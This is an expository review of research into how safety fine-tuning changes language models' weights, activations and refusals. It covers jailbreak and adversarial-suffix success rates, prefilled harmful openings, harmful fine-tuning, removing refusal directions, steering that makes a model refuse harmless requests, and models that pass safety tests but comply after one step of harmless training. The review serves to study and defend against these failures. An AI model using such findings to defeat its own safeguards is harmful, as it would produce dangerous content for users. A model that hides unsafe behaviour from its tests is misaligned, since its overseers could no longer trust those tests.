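The old matrix *W* adds the two input numbers and writes the sum to the first output coordinate. The second output coordinate is always zero. The null space of *W* contains the inputs that it turns into zero, such as (1, −1). Its left null space contains the output directions that it never reaches, here the second coordinate. Suppose a safe request arrives at this layer as (3, 0) and an unsafe one as (2, 1):

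| Input | Output of *W* | Added by *ΔW* | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Unsafe (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (3, 0.1) |

The old matrix gave both requests the same output. After training, the output for the unsafe request has an added small component in a coordinate that nothing else uses, while the output for the safe request is unchanged. Later layers can turn that component into a refusal without disturbing other behaviour. The paper's abstract describes unsafe inputs as going into the weights' null space, but the measurement concerns the left null space, and the old output remains. Real matrices have few completely unused directions, so Jain and colleagues counted a direction as unused if it fell outside those that account for 99% of the matrix's squared size.

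In the example, the two requests already differ before they reach the matrix, and *ΔW* only uses that difference. An actual change of this kind would fit the new-role hypothesis, which says that safety fine-tuning connects existing information to refusal. But the synthetic experiment can't test that hypothesis well, because its artificial language didn't divide combinations into safe and unsafe until safety fine-tuning. The small transformer therefore had to learn the category as well as the response to it.

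The researchers also replaced the old matrix with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising *α* from 0 to 1 increased the separation between safe and unsafe inputs in the model's activations. Raising it above 1 made the supervised model, the weakest of the three, more robust to adversarial inputs while maintaining its performance on safe ones. This intervention is better evidence than the geometry alone because it shows that the direction of the weight change affects refusal.

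To check the results on real models, the study compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The weight change again tended to lie in directions that the original matrices had barely used, and safe and unsafe prompts again formed separate clusters. However, the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so this comparison doesn't isolate safety fine-tuning as the synthetic one does.

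### Why some unsafe inputs escape

The same measurements may explain why some unsafe inputs get past the training. Jain and colleagues built synthetic versions of several known kinds of these inputs, including ones that mix a safe task with an unsafe one and ones in a form that the safety data never covered. The DPO model trained at the higher learning rate still gave the unsafe answer to between 31.5% and 97.2% of them, depending on the kind. The weight change affected the successful inputs about as little as it affected safe ones, and the resulting activations resembled those for safe inputs. In the two-dimensional example, the disguised request would be close to (3, 0) and get no mark.

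On this account, the failure occurs in recognising harm, the first of the three steps in a refusal. But the analysis covered only successful attacks. If refusal depends on *ΔW*, then *ΔW* usually won't have responded to an attack that succeeds, so the result locates the failure without explaining why those inputs resemble safe ones. It also doesn't show that every failure in a real model happens at this step.

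### Toxic neurons that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a different behaviour, toxic language. They used GPT-2 medium, an older and much smaller model that continues text and does not typically refuse. They trained it by DPO on up to 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one non-toxic. On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

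An MLP neuron's key vector *k* holds the pattern that switches it on, and its value vector *v* is what it then adds to the residual stream *x*:

$$\text{contribution} = \sigma(k \cdot x)\, v$$

Here *σ* is the neuron's activation function, which is close to zero for negative inputs. The researchers trained a probe to detect toxic comments and found the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Several of these vectors raised the probability of insults and swear words. DPO barely changed them. Every weight vector in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same vector before DPO, where 1 means an identical direction.

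The input to the toxic neurons had changed instead. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to an offset *δ* in the residual stream, so that a toxic neuron now received

$$k \cdot (x + \delta) = k \cdot x + k \cdot \delta$$

If the first term is 1.2 and the second is −1.5, a neuron that used to be on is now off. Much of the offset came from neurons that are normally inactive. In GPT-2, inactive neurons have slightly negative activations rather than activations of exactly zero. Their value vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to the offset, so multiplying them by negative activations produced a change in the same direction as the offset.

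Lee, Bai and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them. When they made seven of those neurons much easier to activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This shows that the model could still produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO reduced toxicity by bypassing these neurons, since making toxic neurons more active would probably raise toxicity however DPO had reduced it.

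Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that claim directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took each model before DPO, set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, and changed nothing else. If the original explanation were complete, this patch should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. It achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

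The rest came from small shifts in activation spread over all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them now contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, which left a small net reduction. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups and patched all four. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 under DPO. In Mistral-7B it fell to 0.138, lower than the 0.191 that DPO reached. Leaving out the neurons that increased toxicity helps explain why these effects were so large.

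Both studies found that safety training barely changed individual weight vectors. They differ on what those small changes did, and progress on that question required activation patching.

### Divergence by token position

Qi and colleagues compared outputs instead of weights, in work that they first released in June 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They measured how far an aligned model's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's at each position in a response. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

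$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here *x* is a harmful request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position *k*, and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. Qi and colleagues used harmful responses to 330 requests as the answers *y*. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their aligned versions, and in both families the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 early in the response and 0.5 later.

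In a second test, Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal to the base models and let them continue. The aligned models start that way almost every time. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the 330 requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from the base models:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
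|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model can evidently complete a refusal once given the opening words, so safety fine-tuning needs to teach little about that step. An aligned model also has to decide when to refuse, starting refusals after harmful requests but not after harmless ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of that distinction the base model already had, because the experimenters supplied the same opening whatever the request was. A base model given "I cannot" after a request for a pie recipe might well complete that refusal too.

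The corresponding weakness is that an aligned model often continues a response that has already started harmfully. The probability of a whole harmful response *h* is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

and training can bring it to zero by changing only the first factor. The second factor, the probability of going on after a harmful first token, might still be 1. When a response already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens in 57.0%.

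### Training a model to recover

To extend the effect further into the response, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came straight after the request in half of the training draws, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the rest. Ordinary safety data doesn't contain this second kind of example, partly because the text is incoherent and human annotators would be unlikely to write it. They also mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers, to keep its other behaviour stable.

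After this training, the model continued a harmful beginning in 2.8% of cases when the beginning was five tokens long and 4.5% when it was forty. The success rate of an automated search for adversarial text fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests, so the training also helped against a different kind of attack, though less. General ability changed little: the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 46.3 to 46.6, and the score on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers, fell from 51.8 to 49.5. The model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

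The KL divergence at later tokens rose as intended, but Qi and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the direction of the change. Suppose a base model refuses half the time and a trained model refuses 95% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the divergence is about 0.49. It would be the same if the trained model complied 95% of the time. The attack results show that the later tokens moved in a safer direction.

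The same paper also tested harmful fine-tuning with a modified training objective that penalised large changes in the probabilities of the first five tokens and constrained later tokens much less. The attack success rate was 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 88.9% under the standard objective, and 1.9% on Gemma, against 81.6%. This supports a causal role for the opening tokens, at least under this kind of fine-tuning. The protection works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses the modified objective, which is plausible for a company's own fine-tuning service but not for weights that anyone can download.

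### Why later tokens change less

One explanation starts from the base model's habit of continuing whatever it has begun. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign to each next token of a given refusal or harmful answer. For both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. A model that already predicts the rest of a refusal has little left to learn from it. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to

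$$1 - p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model already assigns to that token. At *p* = 0.99, almost no push remains.

The paper's theorem assumes probabilities close to 1 at late positions, but the measured probabilities averaged only around 0.5. At that level the push is half its maximum, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't follow directly. An average of 0.5 can still include many tokens the model predicts with near certainty, and Lyu and colleagues present the measurement as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

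*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a more general argument. It defines the "harm information" of a position as that position's influence on whether the response turns out harmful, and proves that the trained model's divergence from the base model settles at a level that tracks this quantity. Once the harmfulness of a response is determined, later positions get no training signal. The paper concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised, and derives an objective that rewards recovery at every position, much as Qi and colleagues' training examples do.

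Bach and colleagues also attribute the pattern to weak training signals at late positions. They looked at which tokens the base model still gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, with little explicitly harmful content. Such tokens would exist however complete the training was, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others. Their intervention is more informative. They penalised those tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its response, in proportion to how much more probable the base model made them. The model then continued a harmful beginning in 0.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. Like Jain and colleagues' experiment with *α* above 1, this exaggerates the difference that training made. The late differences were small, but evidently they already made harmful continuations less likely.

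Results from 2026 show that the early peak depends on how developers train the model:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with DPO in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models.
- *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. The divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and was very low on general ones.
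- *ShallowDefend* (2026) had the model assess a conversation before committing to a decision. The divergence between aligned and unaligned versions spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that announced the decision, and then faded.

The staged DPO result is in tension with Young's conclusion but doesn't strictly contradict it, because it measures suppression of unsafe tokens, not KL divergence. The pattern in *ShallowDefend* is more informative about mechanism, since the divergence was greatest where the model announced its decision. In an ordinary chat model, that point is the start of the response. The early peak may therefore reflect where the format puts the decision, and need not mean that the model does little computation to reach it.

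### Does a small change mean a shallow one?

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. In the two-dimensional example, *ΔW* is about 7% as large as *W*, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. But if a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 100, the mark of 0.1 becomes 10 and can decide the response. A large change can also have no effect. If a neuron passes positive inputs on unchanged and blocks negative ones, multiplying its key vector by 10 and dividing its value vector by 10 doesn't change what it contributes.

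In real models too, weight changes of the same size can have different effects. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They found the dominant directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change along either those directions or random ones. For the same amount of retained change, the dominant directions improved mathematics more than random ones did, but they also made the models fine-tuned on harmful answers more harmful.

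These directions therefore seem to be ones along which behaviour in general is easy to change, rather than ones specific to safety. The result held when Ponkshe and colleagues used a weight change from safety data alone. It is compatible with the finding of Jain and colleagues that the weight change responds almost only to unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues measured which inputs activate the change, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested what further training along the same directions can do. A direction can respond mainly to unsafe requests in the current model and still be useful for learning mathematics.

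*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can begin by changing the weights at right angles to the directions safety depends on, and still curve into those directions as training continues. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. Comparing weights after only a few steps would therefore badly underestimate the later damage.

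An early peak in divergence is compatible with all three hypotheses, because a model runs every layer over the whole prompt before it produces the first token. Safe output alone doesn't show how a model works either. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models that passed standard safety tests but answered harmful requests after one training step on harmless data.

A low divergence late in a response is also weak evidence of what the model represents there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a response, and read the activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly the further the response had gone, while activations at the ordinary response tokens gave a much weaker signal. A model can therefore carry clear information about harm at a point where its next-token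 probabilities have nearly returned to the base model's.

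## Reading harmfulness from internal representations

Probes can test whether a base model already carries information about harm, and whether safety fine-tuning changes how the model encodes it. Early results suggested that pretraining supplies almost all of this information. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations at the last prompt token. Their accuracy was near chance at the embedding layer, which comes before any processing, and close to 100% a few layers later. The paper argues that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining, not in alignment.

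Some direct comparisons of base and aligned models support the same conclusion. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a detector to 200 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The detector measures the angle between a prompt's activation vector and the main direction of variation among those 200 prompts, and flags prompts with unusual angles. The table gives the detector's AUROC for distinguishing harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset from other Alpaca prompts. The last column is for versions of the instruction-tuned models whose weights no longer write to the refusal direction.

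| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.964 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.959 | 0.942 | 0.937 |

The base models scored slightly higher than the instruction-tuned ones, but the probes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* showed a small difference in the other direction.

Such scores are weaker evidence against the rebuilding hypothesis than they appear, because Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used the same two datasets to probe the base model Llama-3-8B and two safety-trained versions. Its probes easily separated the two sets of prompts in all three models, but the paper warns that they may have picked up source, topic or phrasing. Llorente-Saguer's detector also perfectly separated AdvBench from XSTest's harmless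 but alarming prompts in all six models, although the alarming words should have made this harder than separating AdvBench from ordinary instructions. AdvBench consists mostly of commands and XSTest mostly of questions, so the detector may have responded to the form of the sentence.

### What a probe can mistake for harm

A probe learns whatever best separates the prompts it trains on. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined what probes learn from the activations of instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes scored above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored above 95% on most of those datasets. The probes did far worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. One trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised 41.7% of the prompts in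 AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the malicious prompts but keep their grammar and length, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as malicious. The Llama probe classified only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmless, but 96.0% after GPT-4o had also rephrased them. Alarming words also caused false positives, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as malicious.

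The classifiers in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* may have improved so fast because they needed only the words of the prompt. At the last position, the embedding contains only the last token, so it can't reveal what the prompt is about. A layer or two of attention can bring in the other words.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly capture surface patterns, but their finding applies to the probes they trained, not to everything in the activations. Harm and sentence form coincided in the training data, so the probes could learn to rely on form instead of harm. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each dataset. The models may therefore hold information that the probes missed, although the paper reports these answers only for the original datasets, not for the harder cleaned prompts.

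The comparison most relevant to safety fine-tuning is between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Probes on both versions scored above 99% on familiar datasets. On AdvBench, they scored 33.1% to 46.7% on the base models and 34.2% to 43.4% on the instruction-tuned ones. If these probes rely on wording, the similar scores show that both versions encode wording, but not whether they represent harm equally well.

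Three controls help to separate harm from wording:

- A word-count baseline trains a classifier on the text alone. Only the probe's advantage over this classifier can be evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.
- Held-out categories or datasets test the probe on kinds of prompt that were absent from its training, where memorised topic words are less useful.
- Matched harmless prompts share the wording or structure of the harmful ones, so the probe can't rely on either.

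### Harm categories across OLMo's training

The OLMo 3 models come with checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training. An exploratory study used 39 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, from its random initial weights to the final instruct version. It covered seven categories of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category at each checkpoint, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from harmful prompts in the BeaverTails dataset and harmless prompts in Alpaca. They took all measurements at layer 15, where the final model best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. This choice may slightly favour the later checkpoints.

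On new prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was already about 0.9 at initialisation, before any training. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a direction can separate prompts by the words they contain. The researchers then used a language model to paraphrase the test prompts. The AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy.

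With the cleaned prompts from Wang and colleagues as the harmless examples, the AUROC started near chance and rose during pretraining, which is a more plausible learning curve. With the rephrased prompts, which differ from the harmful ones in form, the AUROC was again high at some early checkpoints. The results with the cleaned prompts are fairly good evidence that pretraining creates information about harm, because a difference in sentence form can't easily explain them.

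The directions changed in three phases: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. Directions within a phase were similar to one another, but less similar to those from other phases. The largest single shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. This shift was nearly the same for every category, which suggests that the harm directions moved because the whole activation space changed. Safety examples are a small part of the supervised data, so much of the shift may come from learning to follow instructions.

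The categories never merged into one direction. Violence, financial crime, drug abuse and non-violent crime stayed close together. Privacy was furthest from the general harm direction throughout, and hate speech was also some way from it, but both moved closer during supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary text may mark these two harms less clearly than violence, which would have left the model more to learn about them in later training. The wording and labelling of the BeaverTails prompts could also explain the pattern.

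To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers steered the final model with directions from six checkpoints. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Directions from the start of pretraining made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect on refusal. Those from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly in the expected way, and those from post-training had much stronger effects. Adding them sometimes made the model refuse nearly every prompt, while subtracting them lowered the refusal rate only slightly.

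These results don't show that fine-tuning improved the representation of harm. In an aligned model, a difference in means mixes harm with refusal, so the later directions may work better because they include a refusal signal. They may also work better because they come from models whose activations are more similar to the final model's.

### What remains after controlling for words

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied all three controls to base models. XSTest pairs each kind of harmless prompt with a similarly worded dangerous one, such as killing a Python process with killing a person. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups of these prompts and tested it on an eighth. The best text-only classifier, which used word counts, reached an AUROC of 0.728, while the probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931. Pretraining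 therefore produces information about harm that these text-only classifiers miss.

Tsatsos then applied each base model's probe, without retraining, to the developer's instruction-tuned version. The table also gives the scores of new probes trained on the tuned models, and the angle between the safe-to-unsafe directions in the two versions.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned, same probe | Instruction-tuned, new probe | Rotation |
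|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The rebuilding hypothesis predicts that a base model's probe will transfer badly. These probes lost almost nothing, even where the direction had rotated by more than 30°. An invented example in two dimensions shows how both can happen. Suppose the probe reads only the first coordinate, so that *w* = (1, 0). In the base model, the average harmful prompt differs from the average harmless one by (2, 0), and after training by (2, 1.2). The direction has rotated by about 31°, but

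$$w \cdot (2, 0) = w \cdot (2, 1.2) = 2$$

The probe's scores still differ by the same amount, because the change is at right angles to what it reads.

A rotation may also have nothing to do with safety. Tsatsos also tested reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training the same base models on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Their safety directions rotated by 30.5° to 35.1°, but directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by comparable amounts.

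The evidence for a representation of harm in base models was weaker on OR-Bench, an independent collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The same text-only classifier scored 0.640 at telling the two apart, and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. Llama's probe beat the classifier by only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At their default threshold, the four probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts, so they were responding partly to how dangerous a request sounded.

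Harder tests also show a gain from later training. In all four families, the new probes scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher on the instruction-tuned models than on the base models. The differences are larger in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025), which trained a detector on activations from several layers and tested it on eight harmful-content datasets. It measured performance with F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of harmful prompts that the detector finds with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

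| Model | Version | HarmBench | XSTest | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Base | 97.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| | Instruct | 99.6 | 97.4 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 94.5 | 71.4 | 77.6 |
| | Instruct | 99.2 | 96.1 | 87.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | Base | 93.3 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| | Instruct | 98.5 | 96.9 | 90.2 |

On HarmBench, the base models were already close to their instruct versions, but on XSTest they were 14 to 25 points behind. Nearly all of OLMo 2's gain came from supervised fine-tuning, which raised the average from 80.0 to 89.6. DPO then added less than a point.

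This is some of the better evidence that post-training changes the representation of harm and not only how the model uses it. It isn't conclusive, because F1 depends on a threshold, and a threshold that suits one dataset can fail on another. Instruction tuning may also make existing information easier to read at the end of the prompt, where the model must prepare an answer instead of continuing the text. In four aligned models, the detector erred more often on less obvious harms. It misclassified 23.7% of prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination, 14.8% of those about private individuals and 12.9% of those about copyright, but none about violence or cyberattacks.

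### Directions that safety fine-tuning adds

Instead of asking what a probe can read before and after training, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, analysed the change in activations itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The average harmfulness score of its responses to them fell from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer, they looked for the linear map that best turned the old activations into the new ones:

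$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{\text{after}} - (W x_{\text{before}} + b) \rVert^2$$

If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I* and *b* would be zero. Pan and colleagues decomposed *W* − *I* into orthogonal directions and ranked them by how much of the change each accounted for.

With supervised fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for almost all of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed to account for the change was highest around layer 20. In the middle layers, the largest direction responded mainly to words for the harmful subject, such as "divisive" and "ideologies". In the later layers, the largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse about as well as a trained probe did.

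Smaller directions responded to how a request was framed. One responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and worked against the main refusal direction in a later layer. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and weakly supported refusal. A third responded when an imaginary scenario came with a demand for a cheerful, helpful opening. When this third direction was removed, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others.

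Pan and colleagues started from an already aligned model, so their results describe additional safety training, not the first appearance of refusal. Their method also finds only what training changed. They point out that an existing ability to recognise toxic content might not appear in *W* − *I*. The smaller directions are therefore compatible with the new-role hypothesis that training connects existing information about role-play or fiction to refusal.

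Models fine-tuned for safety seem to rely on surface cues, much as probes do. After fine-tuning with 80 examples of each kind of jailbreak, the success rates of four established kinds fell to 12% or less, but requests reworded to avoid the words that had most influenced refusal still succeeded 42% of the time.

### Refusals for different reasons

A probe that separates refused prompts from answered ones may detect refusal for any reason. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set might ask for the phone number of a fictional character, a private resident, a national library and a building's management office. A model should refuse the first for lack of knowledge and the second for safety, and answer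 the other two.

The matching made the task harder than in studies that draw harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets. Probes separated safety refusals from their matched controls with an accuracy of 82% to 86%, compared with the 98% or more that Wang and colleagues' probes reached on familiar datasets. Son and colleagues then trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other:

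| Model | Safety probe on knowledge refusals | Knowledge probe on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, official instruct version | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama-3-8B, after further refusal training | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, official instruct version | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after further refusal training | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma-2-9B, official instruct version | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma-2-9B, after further refusal training | 0.863 | 0.595 |

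Safety probes transferred well, while knowledge probes did little better than chance. The asymmetry persisted when the order of training changed, and it also appeared in two newer models. Son and colleagues call the official instruct versions "base" models, but these had already learned to refuse. Their results therefore show that further refusal training barely changed the asymmetry, but not whether it already existed after pretraining.

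Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on a shared refusal signal, and knowledge refusals more on signals of their own, but their prompts allow a simpler explanation. For both kinds of refusal, the control prompts often replace an obscure or private target with a public institution, so a safety probe that had learned this contrast would also work on knowledge refusals. They also kept only sets of prompts in which every model refused and answered as intended. In the safety pairs, the harmful prompts were therefore also the refused ones, and a probe could succeed by detecting either harm or refusal.

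### Information that a model may not use

Even if a probe detects harm rather than vocabulary, this doesn't show that the model uses that information to decide whether to refuse. Probes on the randomly initialised OLMo model had an AUROC of about 0.9, although the model could not refuse anything. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives a more realistic example. Its probes detected harm with about 70% accuracy whether or not the test prompts had the same grammatical form as the training prompts, but the success rate of harmful requests varied strongly with their form. The information the probes detected therefore did not determine by itself whether the models refused.

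Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, looked for directions that matter more after alignment and then tested whether refusal depended on them. They compared the covariance matrices *Σ* of aligned and base activations on the same prompts, and chose the direction

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1}\; v^{\top}\left(\Sigma_{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}}\right)v$$

With *α* set to 100, this favours directions along which activations vary in the aligned model but hardly at all in the base model. In four aligned models, the average activations for new harmful and harmless prompts were 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations apart along these directions. The harmful and harmless prompts had similar lengths but came from different datasets, so differences in vocabulary could explain part of the separation.

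The researchers turned these measurements into a fragility score, intended to indicate before any further training how easily a model will lose its refusals:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\bigl(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\bigr)$$

Here *d* is the separation at layer *ℓ*, *L* is the number of layers and *r* is the difference-in-means direction of Arditi and colleagues. The score is high when harmful and harmless prompts separate strongly in late layers along directions unlike *r*. Among five models that started out safe, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score. After fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, it complied with 68% of harmful requests on average, while the other four complied with all of them. With only five models, the one exception would have the lowest score one time in five by chance. Gemma also reached full compliance after some of the smaller fine-tunes.

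The ablation results in *Skin-Deep* are more informative about what refusal depends on. In four of six models, removing at least one of the candidate directions reduced refusals, while removing a random direction barely changed them. The effective direction differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was the direction of greatest overall variation, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it was the difference in means. A direction's share of the variation in activations was a poor predictor of whether removing it would weaken refusal.

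## Steering experiments that separate judging harm from refusing

Experiments that change a model's activations can show what causes a refusal, which probes can't. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing it led the model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and adding it led the model to refuse harmless ones.

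### What the refusal direction might represent

Both results make sense if the direction is a signal to refuse, but they make equal sense if it represents harm and the model refuses whatever it judges harmful. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers added the direction and asked Gemma 7B for three physical benefits of yoga. The model declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Steering may have made the model judge yoga dangerous, or it may have forced a refusal that the model then justified with a stock reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger, and they use the name "refusal direction" only to describe its effect.

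The surface-response hypothesis is wrong if a representation of harm directly causes refusals. But if refusals come from a signal to refuse that doesn't represent harm, that signal could be all that safety fine-tuning added.

Another experiment in the paper provides weak evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. An adversarial suffix is text, usually meaningless to people, added to the end of a request to stop a model from refusing it. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, one such suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction at the last token to about its level for harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues (2023) had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. These results are consistent if harm and refusal have separate directions, but would conflict if they shared one. The evidence is weak because the Qwen experiment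 used a single suffix on a single model.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

A chat model's prompt template puts a few marker tokens between the user's last word and the model's response. Arditi and colleagues computed their directions at these closing tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), compares the last token of the instruction with the last token of the whole prompt. The researchers had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the closing tokens are missing. The model has already read the whole instruction before it reaches the closing tokens, so something that matters for refusal seems to happen at those tokens.

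Harm and refusal usually coincide, so the study needed prompts where they come apart. Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused. The groups in which the model behaved correctly served as reference clusters. For every other prompt, the researchers measured which cluster its activation *x* resembled more:

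$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here *μ* is the centre of a cluster, and a positive score means that the prompt looks more like a refused harmful one. The groups in which the model misbehaved changed sides between the two positions:

| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
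| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

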